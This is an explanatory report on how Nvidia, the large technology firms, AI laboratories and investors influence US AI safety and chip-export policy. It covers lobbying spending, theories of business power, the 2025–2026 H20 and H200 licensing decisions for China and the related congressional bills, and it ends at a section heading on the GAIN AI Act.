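# Corporate influence on US AI safety policy: Nvidia, the large technology companies, the investment boom and the China argument

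## Who shapes US AI policy and how business influence works

US AI policy consists of the laws, executive orders, export licences and informal agreements that the federal government and the states use to try to steer how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. There is no general federal AI statute. By October 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current two-year session, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to a count by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, cited in the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The White House has preferred voluntary commitments from the companies, which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) call self-policing in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

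AI safety policy is the part of AI policy that deals with large-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These harms include models helping people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, and humans losing control of AI. The companies these rules would bind are some of the richest in history, and critics say they have bought their way out of regulation. The companies and their allies answer that officials listened because the case was good. They argue that AI brings growth and military strength, and that a country that restricts its own laboratories may lose to China. Both accounts could be partly true, and they are hard to tell apart because voting records don't show whether a vote resulted from lobbying pressure or the strength of the arguments.

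### Who wants what

Nvidia, a chip designer in California, sells most of the processors on which companies build and run large AI models. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion (about 93%) came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia reported $57.0 billion for the same quarter a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it kept about three dollars in every four after paying for production, which companies with close competitors rarely manage. But it does have competitors: AMD sells rival chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's revenue, according to Sina Finance's *英伟达三季度营收1158亿美元，季环比增长20.3%、同比增* (2026).

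Export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods to other countries, directly cost Nvidia money by limiting its buyers, including those in China. Safety rules on models affect it indirectly, since fewer or smaller training runs would mean fewer chips. The company's dealings with Washington now extend to its own management. In November 2026, the board reinstated Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, as chief executive after he had stepped down. It said that input from senior levels of the US government had left it confident that his return "poses no national security risk" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*).

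The hyperscalers most involved in AI policy are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They build models, and several also own stakes in the laboratories that rent their computing power (Microsoft in OpenAI, Amazon and Google in Anthropic). They want land, electricity and permits for data centres, and would prefer one lenient set of federal rules to fifty sets of state rules. Their interests on chips don't always match Nvidia's, because while supply is short, a chip sold to China is one that an American cloud company can't buy.

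AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic want predictable rules and the freedom to release models. Anthropic asks for more regulation than most of its rivals do. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its staff may well believe the case they make, but the company's commercial interest is as plain as Nvidia's. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors, and a rule that requires safety work Anthropic already does costs its rivals more.

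Venture investors, most vocally the firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that safety rules protect incumbents from competition, because Google can absorb the cost of a compliance department and a start-up with ten employees can't. These investors own stakes in start-ups, so they have a financial interest in the rules. Some of their political money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

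On the other side, safety groups want outside testing of models, reports of serious incidents and some power to stop a dangerous release. They have no product to sell and depend on donations, but their donors have interests too. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook whose philanthropy pays for much of this work, was an early investor in Anthropic, as opponents of regulation often point out. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", which is an overstatement given what Anthropic spends in favor of regulation.

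China hawks sit in both parties. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, agree on little else, but both want to keep the best chips out of China, and being tough on China loses a politician few votes. Populist critics include Josh Hawley on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left. They talk about jobs, children, electricity bills and the wealth of technology owners more than about runaway AI, and voters reward them for it, particularly where a data centre is being built nearby. A safety bill usually needs votes from China hawks and populists, who support it for reasons largely unrelated to its sponsors' own.

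### Why chips matter to safety policy

Chip sales are often a matter of trade policy, but they also matter to safety because chips are the one ingredient of frontier AI that a government can readily control. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues make this argument at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town, so a large project is hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, which is impossible with a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and the operations they perform, so a law can set a numerical threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations.

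Chip supply also depends on very few firms. Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs to produce them.

Governing AI through chips has limits. Smugglers move chips across borders, and algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a fixed computing threshold soon misses models as capable as the ones it was written to catch. The concentration of the chip industry makes chips easier to govern, but it also creates a political difficulty, because a government would have to regulate a handful of extremely profitable companies.

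### The routes by which policy is made

Export licensing is the least public way for companies to influence AI policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, can put a chip on a control list, require a licence for its sale, and grant or refuse that licence in consultation with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Congress does not vote on these decisions, and the law keeps individual applications confidential. A company that wants a different decision has to persuade a few officials or the president.

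An executive order is nearly as quick. The president uses it to instruct federal agencies, within the powers and money Congress has already given them, and the next president can cancel it. Biden's AI order lasted about fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

An ordinary bill must pass committees in both chambers, get a House majority and the votes of 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and then be signed by the president or get a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Members can avoid some of these steps by attaching measures to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and colleagues who vote against it risk appearing to oppose the troops. The leaders of the armed services committees settle the final text largely in private, and they can drop a provision without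 a recorded vote.

States can pass their own laws, and a law in California or New York can change what a company does nationwide, since few companies want to run two versions of a safety programme. Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A president cannot do this alone, but can order lawsuits against states or threaten to withhold federal money from them.

Voluntary agreements bypass all of this, and companies help write them. Lau and colleagues report that in October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that is to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was formerly managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. Another, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic that month for documents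 on recent security incidents. The administration thus relies on companies to police themselves while also using old consumer-protection law against them, and a theory of business influence should account for that.

### Two kinds of business power

Political scientists distinguish between instrumental and structural power. A business gets instrumental power through actions such as lobbying, donating, gaining access to officials and hiring them. It has structural power even without acting, because officials already fear losing investment, jobs or growth.

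The classic statement of structural power is Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). Lindblom argued that in a market economy, private managers decide where people work, what gets built and how fast the economy grows, but voters blame the government when these go badly. Officials can forbid a company to do something but can't order it to invest, so they have to offer inducements, and they come to treat executives as people who perform a public function rather than as just another interest group. Executives don't need to conspire or even contact officials to have this influence, which Lindblom called the "privileged position of business".

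A permanent advantage can't explain why business wins in some periods and loses in others. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) points out that American business repeatedly lost fights over pollution and consumer safety in the late 1960s and early 1970s, under the same capitalist system in which it won before and after. Structural power must therefore vary, most obviously with whether officials believe a company's threat to invest elsewhere. A company can build a data centre in Texas instead of Virginia, but it is much less clear that a frontier laboratory could leave the United States, where its staff, investors and chip supply all are.

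George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) examines the opposite case, industries that want to be regulated. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few firms and costs each consumer a little, so the firms organise and the consumers don't notice. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where lorries competed less with railways and where farmers relied on them more. Much of the modern idea of regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's, comes from this work. Applied to AI, it supports the venture investors' suspicion of Anthropic, because requiring a licence to train frontier models would favour companies that already have the lawyers to deal with it. It fits less well with the many companies that lobby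 against any rule at all. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), call that variant corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of acquiring it.

Pepper Culpepper argues that business has more influence over policy when the public pays little attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which mattered greatly to managers but interested few other people. Managers generally got the rules they wanted because politicians deferred to their expertise and no votes depended on the result. Once the public starts paying attention, Culpepper says, a politician can gain by defying business, and the expertise counts for less. If that holds for AI, companies should do best over export licences and closed NDAA negotiations, and worse over data centres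 or children's chatbots. But public attention need not favour regulation, since voters who are thinking about China may well want fewer rules.

### What lobbying money buys

Instrumental power leaves records, because federal law makes organisations disclose what they spend on lobbying. Four companies show the range.

| Federal lobbying, $ millions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, latest comparable filings |
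|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 | about 19 (January–September) |
| Nvidia | – | about 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.25 (April–June only) |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | just under 3 | 2.2 (January–June) |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 (January–June) |

The 2025 figures for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI come from Issue One, a bipartisan political reform group, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Nvidia's 2024 figure is calculated from the nearly eightfold rise reported in the same article. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Quartz (2026). For both OpenAI and Anthropic, the figures for earlier years come from PowerMap (2026), and those for the first half of 2026 come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta's figures for the first two years come from its federal disclosures. Its 2026 total is the sum of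 $7.1 million in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), nearly $6 million in the second (Issue One) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

The other hyperscalers' lobbying spending falls in between. Issue One puts Alphabet, Google's parent, at $5.3 million and Microsoft at about $3 million for the second quarter of 2026. Amazon spent $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

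Meta's lobbyists also work on issues such as privacy, digital taxes and content moderation, so its $26 million covers much more than AI. Counts also differ between sources. The Project On Government Oversight reports that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second, which implies roughly $6.1 million for the second quarter. Issue One's figures for the same companies in that quarter add up to $4.4 million. One possible reason for the gap is that payments to outside lobbying firms were counted twice. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own total should already include these payments, so the firms' reports should not be added to it.

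The sums are also small. LegiList puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.33 billion, and the eight technology firms in Issue One's tally spent $71 million, a little over 1% of it. At the pace of its autumn 2026 quarter, Nvidia's revenue matches its entire 2025 lobbying spending in under six minutes. Nvidia could spend fifty times more if it chose to, and it does seem to be choosing to spend more. *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company formed a federal political action committee in August.

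The money pays mostly for people. Six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune. Some of them used to work in Congress. The law firm DLA Piper, which has OpenAI as a client, employs both Richard Burr, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, according to Bloomberg Government.

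Lobbying totals barely reflect access to senior officials. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes how Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke several times a day with officials, including Howard Lutnick, who oversaw BIS as commerce secretary. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found $4.97 million in Nvidia's own 2025 reports and could not trace about $3.7 million of the CBS total. The phone calls cost almost nothing, but they are probably more important than the dispute over the total.

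The best-known study of whether lobbying works is Frank Baumgartner and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They identified 98 issues by asking a sample of Washington lobbyists what they had been working on, interviewed 315 people, and followed each issue for four years, from 1999 to 2002. By the end, policy hadn't changed at all on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money to spend on lobbying won about half the time. Support from more senior government officials was a much better predictor of success, with a win rate of around three-quarters.

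The study may understate the influence of money. Rich and poor organisations often lobbied on the same side, which blurs the comparison. More importantly, existing policy already reflects past lobbying, so wealthy groups were often defending what they had won years before, and most of them kept it. The study also predates the super PACs, and it scored whole issues rather than the wording of individual clauses. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimates the financial return on lobbying over energy bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008. Lobbying barely changed a provision's chance of passing, yet the average return was above 130% because the provisions were worth so much. For a company with revenues like Nvidia's, a tiny shift in the odds would repay a very large campaign.

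There is less research on AI companies in particular. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, thirteen named direct advocacy and ten named influence over academic research. The interviews are useful for identifying where to look for influence, but they record what experts believe and cannot show that a given policy would have come out differently without that influence.

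### The feasible set, and a test for influence

The feasible set is the range of policies that a government could enact and keep in force, given who can block them. The standard name for the people or bodies that must agree to a change is "veto players", from George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002).

In a hypothetical case, a senator proposes that laboratories must obtain a federal licence before they release a frontier model. Sixty-two senators would vote for the bill, the House would pass it and the president would sign it. But it has to go through a committee, and the chair, whose state expects a huge new data centre, won't put it on the agenda. Licensing is then no longer an option, although a clear majority wants it. The Senate can only pass a mild bill on incident reporting, which the chair accepts, or do nothing. The reporting bill passes 90 to 10, and no senator has had to vote against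 licensing. The laboratories welcome the result, and newspapers describe it as a compromise.

The chair may have refused because a lobbyist called, which would be instrumental power. The chair may instead have been thinking about the data centre without anyone calling, which would be structural power. Or the chair may simply consider licensing a bad idea, for reasons unrelated to any company's influence. The public record is the same in all three cases, so an outcome that a company wanted does not prove that the company caused it.

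The problem is worse because only a few bills in every hundred become law in any Congress, which gives opponents of a new rule an advantage from the start. Nearly all of the 99 AI bills would fail even if no company lobbied.

The same questions therefore apply to each of nine disputes between 2024 and December 2026, some of which industry won and some of which it lost. What was the proposal? Who opposed it, and through which channel? What was the outcome? What other than corporate influence could explain that outcome, such as an official's own convictions, a bargain with Beijing, a badly drafted bill or a rival industry? The case for influence gets stronger if an official changed course soon after meeting a company and nothing else had happened in between, if participants or documents describe what passed between them, or if a similar proposal fared differently where the company stayed out.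 A sign of structural power is that officials bring up jobs and investment before any company has asked them to.

Capture is harder to prove than influence because it also requires an independent account of what the public interest was. A policy that a company lobbied for may also serve the public. Influence can be present even when a company fails to stop a law, if the version that passed is weaker than the one it fought. The same standards apply to companies that ask for regulation. Crediting Anthropic when a bill it supports becomes law takes as much evidence as blaming Nvidia for a bill that died.

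## Nvidia's licences to sell H20 and H200 chips to China

Through 2025 and 2026, Nvidia tried to persuade the executive branch to let it sell AI chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had first restricted such chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which made the later changes, justifies the controls by saying that China could use AI models trained on advanced chips to improve its weapons and surveillance. Applications to sell there faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse them unless something unusual persuaded them otherwise. By then, a member of Congress had already passed on to BIS a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take whatever business American firms gave up, which is the argument Nvidia later made. BIS replied that it shared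 the concern about the United States acting alone, but kept the controls.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main legal measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. Data sheets count the same way, so in practice one takes the data-sheet figure in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the number of bits in each number. The bit length is there because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a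 second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and its score is 15,832 either way. (Nvidia's headline figures are often twice as high, because they assume that the chip can skip zeros. The legal formula doesn't allow for that.)

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, trillions | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
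| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The H20's TPP is just under half of that, and the H200's is 3.3 times as much. To stop buyers from getting round the limit with many small chips, the rules also set lower TPP thresholds for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip needs a licence from a TPP of 2,400 if its density is at least 1.6, and from 1,600 if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. It is 32 points of TPP below the first of these thresholds and 0.3 below the density required for the second. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the thresholds after the 2023 rule stopped sales of the chips it had previously made for China.

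TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights for each token. An H20 can read a model with 70 billion weights, stored in 70 gigabytes, about 57 times a second, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens a second. The limit is 48 for an H100, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast, and 69 for an H200. Arithmetic speed matters more when operators serve many users with each read, and it matters most for training. But the H20 was a much better chip for running models than its TPP suggested.

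### The diffusion rule and the H20

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule was meant to regulate the global spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them, and about 120 countries in between faced caps. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass". Microsoft and Oracle also objected, as did governments in the middle group. Anthropic wanted BIS to keep the rule and tighten parts of it.

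On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, where Nvidia announced a large sale to Humain, a state-backed company. Nvidia wanted the rule withdrawn, but the withdrawal is weak evidence of its influence, because a new president hardly needs lobbying to drop a rule that his predecessor issued in his last week in office and that annoyed so many governments.

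The H20 is a better test of Nvidia's influence, and the company at first failed to prevent restrictions on the chip. In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. NPR then reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20. But officials told Nvidia on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. They cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, which addressed the gap in the TPP formula. Nvidia had announced plans on 14 April to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, but this didn't prevent the requirement either. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips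 and components it could no longer use.

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Two cabinet members explained the decision on television the next day, although Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* calls it a quiet reversal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks with China. Lutnick linked the decision to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets and said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

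The licences took several weeks to arrive. Huang saw Trump again on 6 August, and the Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing them two days later. In return, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip. Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% and that Huang had negotiated a lower share. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

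### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

Huang also wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Trump said he would raise it with Xi Jinping when they met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, but he did not. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had talked him out of it.

The compromise was to allow sales of the H200. Huang met Trump on 3 December, and on 8 December Trump announced that he had told Xi the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the chip. The government would get a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, and AMD's MI325X also qualified. In the same week as the announcement, congressional negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill.

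The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP threshold for requiring a licence stayed at 4,800, so an H200 still needs one. AMD's chip is just under the new TPP limit at 20,800, according to the data-centre company Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and every full Blackwell chip is well over it.

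The conditions require an exporter to certify that American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale, and that it will ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers have to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. Much of this depends on the exporter's own certification, which BIS says it will check by whatever methods it considers appropriate. BIS took no public comments before issuing this rule, because the export control law exempts such rules from the usual notice and comment. In 2023 it had reviewed 43 public comments on its first set of controls.

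The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. BIS was supposed to judge each case on its merits.

### Whether the government may take a share

The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. Taking 15% of sales in return for a licence looks a lot like both an export tax and an application fee. Nvidia's agreement to pay would be a weak defence, because it couldn't sell the chips to China without paying. The administration could more plausibly argue that the export clause doesn't apply to H20s made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China, because they never left an American state.

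Officials designed a sturdier arrangement for the H200. The new rule applies only to exports from the United States, and shipments from abroad still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC's chips therefore have to travel from Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, before they go to China. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), this route was designed so that the government could collect the money. Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president tax imports that threaten national security.

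An import tariff is much easier to defend in court than an export tax. But sending the chips through the United States also makes them exports from a state, which the H20s were not, and a judge might treat the tariff as an export tax because it exempts most chips that stay in the country. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it rose with the value of their cargo and not with their use of the port. The 25% tariff also rises with the value of the chips. Someone would have to sue, though, and the companies that pay the tariff may have little reason to, since they profit from the licences.

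### Beijing's response

China began discouraging purchases within weeks of the July 2025 reversal. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials told large companies to avoid the chip. By the time BIS published its H200 rule, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" that chip too, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The US later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong.

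Beijing then allowed some H200s into China. Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for running the models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* (2026). The article also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run the chips that must stay there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

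On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's brief resignation, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The backlog of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong probably explains it. Most of those chips can't have been included in that quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200.

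BIS had also issued a rule the day before, but it deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries. Overseas data centres that serve these companies must now identify their users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion".

Losing the H200 trade costs Nvidia little for now, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue in the quarter. Nvidia may still do well in China with weaker products. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million export-compliant graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

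### Do chip sales slow China's chip industry or help its AI?

Huang's case for selling is mostly about software. Programmers write AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and nearly two decades of tools built for it make it hard to switch. Huang says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He argues that if they can't buy Nvidia chips, they will write for Huawei's, Huawei will fix the faults they find, and it will soon have a complete rival system to sell in the Gulf and South-East Asia. Huawei would also get the revenue, which would pay for its next chip. In May 2025 Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50%, down from 95% four years earlier, and called export controls a failure. In April 2026 he said that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted by Technopolis News. Kessler made a similar argument when the Bureau of Industry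 and Security (BIS) issued the H200 rule, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau.

Critics reply that chips sold to Chinese data centres train Chinese models as soon as they are installed, regardless of any benefit to CUDA. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In July 2025 former officials and experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick that even the H20 would speed up China's frontier AI because it is good at running models.

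The dispute is mainly about whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. If it lacks customers, each Nvidia sale takes one away and slows Huawei down. If it can already sell everything it makes, each Nvidia chip adds to China's total. The evidence points strongly to a shortage of chips. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's output would amount to about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Both men had policies to defend, and Kessler's agency went on to license the H200 anyway. But prices also point to a shortage, because buyers wouldn't pay so much if Chinese substitutes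 were plentiful. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

The quantities are large by Chinese standards. Huawei's 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has a TPP of about 12,000, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about as much processing power as 790,000 910Cs. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 910Cs in all of 2026. Even the 10,000 chips that one company received make a substantial training cluster. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

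Huang has stronger evidence for his claim that it is hard to leave Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 but went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures. But that dependence had lasted through almost three years of export controls, so it doesn't seem to require large sales. China was also trying to replace foreign chips before the American controls, having set up its national chip investment fund in 2014. The controls probably made that effort more urgent, and Huang may be right about the 2030s.

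Beijing's own rules are the strongest objection to the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on Nvidia, because Chinese companies aren't free to choose Nvidia. Chinese officials allow H200s for training models, where domestic chips are weakest, and reserve the larger job of running models for domestic suppliers. This gives Chinese laboratories the computing power they lack and still guarantees Huawei its customers. These import limits, not the American licensing conditions, have also kept the harm that critics feared fairly small so far.

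### How much Huang's access explains

Three times in 2025, the administration moved in Nvidia's favour within days of a meeting between Huang and Trump. The August meeting is the strongest sign of Huang's influence, because the licences had been stuck for weeks and Trump himself described haggling with Huang over the price. Frequent calls between Nvidia's general counsel and officials such as Lutnick also suggest that the company had influence. Reuters notes that the January rule followed months of lobbying by Huang. But neither the April dinner nor the October push for Blackwell succeeded.

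Trade bargaining explains the general direction better. The United States tightened the H20 rules as the tariff war escalated in April 2025 and loosened them after a truce, and the H200 decision came weeks after Trump and Xi met. The pattern continued into 2026. According to Tang, Trump suggested in November that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. But trade bargaining is a poor explanation for the choice of concession. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese negotiators wanted relief on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own processors. They got finished Nvidia chips instead, which Beijing then told its companies not to buy. That choice makes more sense if an American company had been asking for it.

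Revenue can't have been the main motive, because a 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips raises at most $600 million, roughly what the federal government collects in an hour. The government's 25% share may have helped politically, since it let Trump present looser export controls as a good deal. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes him as saying that the H200 policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. That could reflect structural power, but the remark is weak evidence of it because Nvidia had been making the same case for most of a year.

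Trump's own instincts are the hardest explanation to separate from Huang's influence. In 2018, long before Huang had any special access, Trump lifted a crippling export ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, as a favour to Xi and in return for a $1 billion fine. In August 2025 his administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel. He might well have sold chip licences to anyone who asked. AMD got the same terms with a much smaller campaign, although it may just have benefited from Nvidia's.

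Trump seems to have had no settled view of Nvidia when he returned to office. In July 2025 he told an audience that he had thought about breaking the company up before he learned more about it and about Huang. Most likely, Trump was already willing to trade away export controls, and Huang's access helped determine which chips he let Nvidia sell, when, and how much he asked for in return. Rubio and other advisers were still able to stop the sale of Blackwell chips, so officials inside the administration could limit Nvidia's gains without a vote in Congress.

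## Chip export bills in Congress, 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress have twice tried to take some chip export decisions away from the president by attaching controls to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. In 2025 they used the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators dropped in December. In 2026 they used the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. All three are in the final text that negotiators released on 8 December 2026, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of 9 December, Congress looked set to pass the bill within days, but neither chamber had voted on that text. Nvidia lobbied against chip limits in both years, so comparing them gives some idea of how much its opposition affected the outcome.

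### The GAIN AI Act

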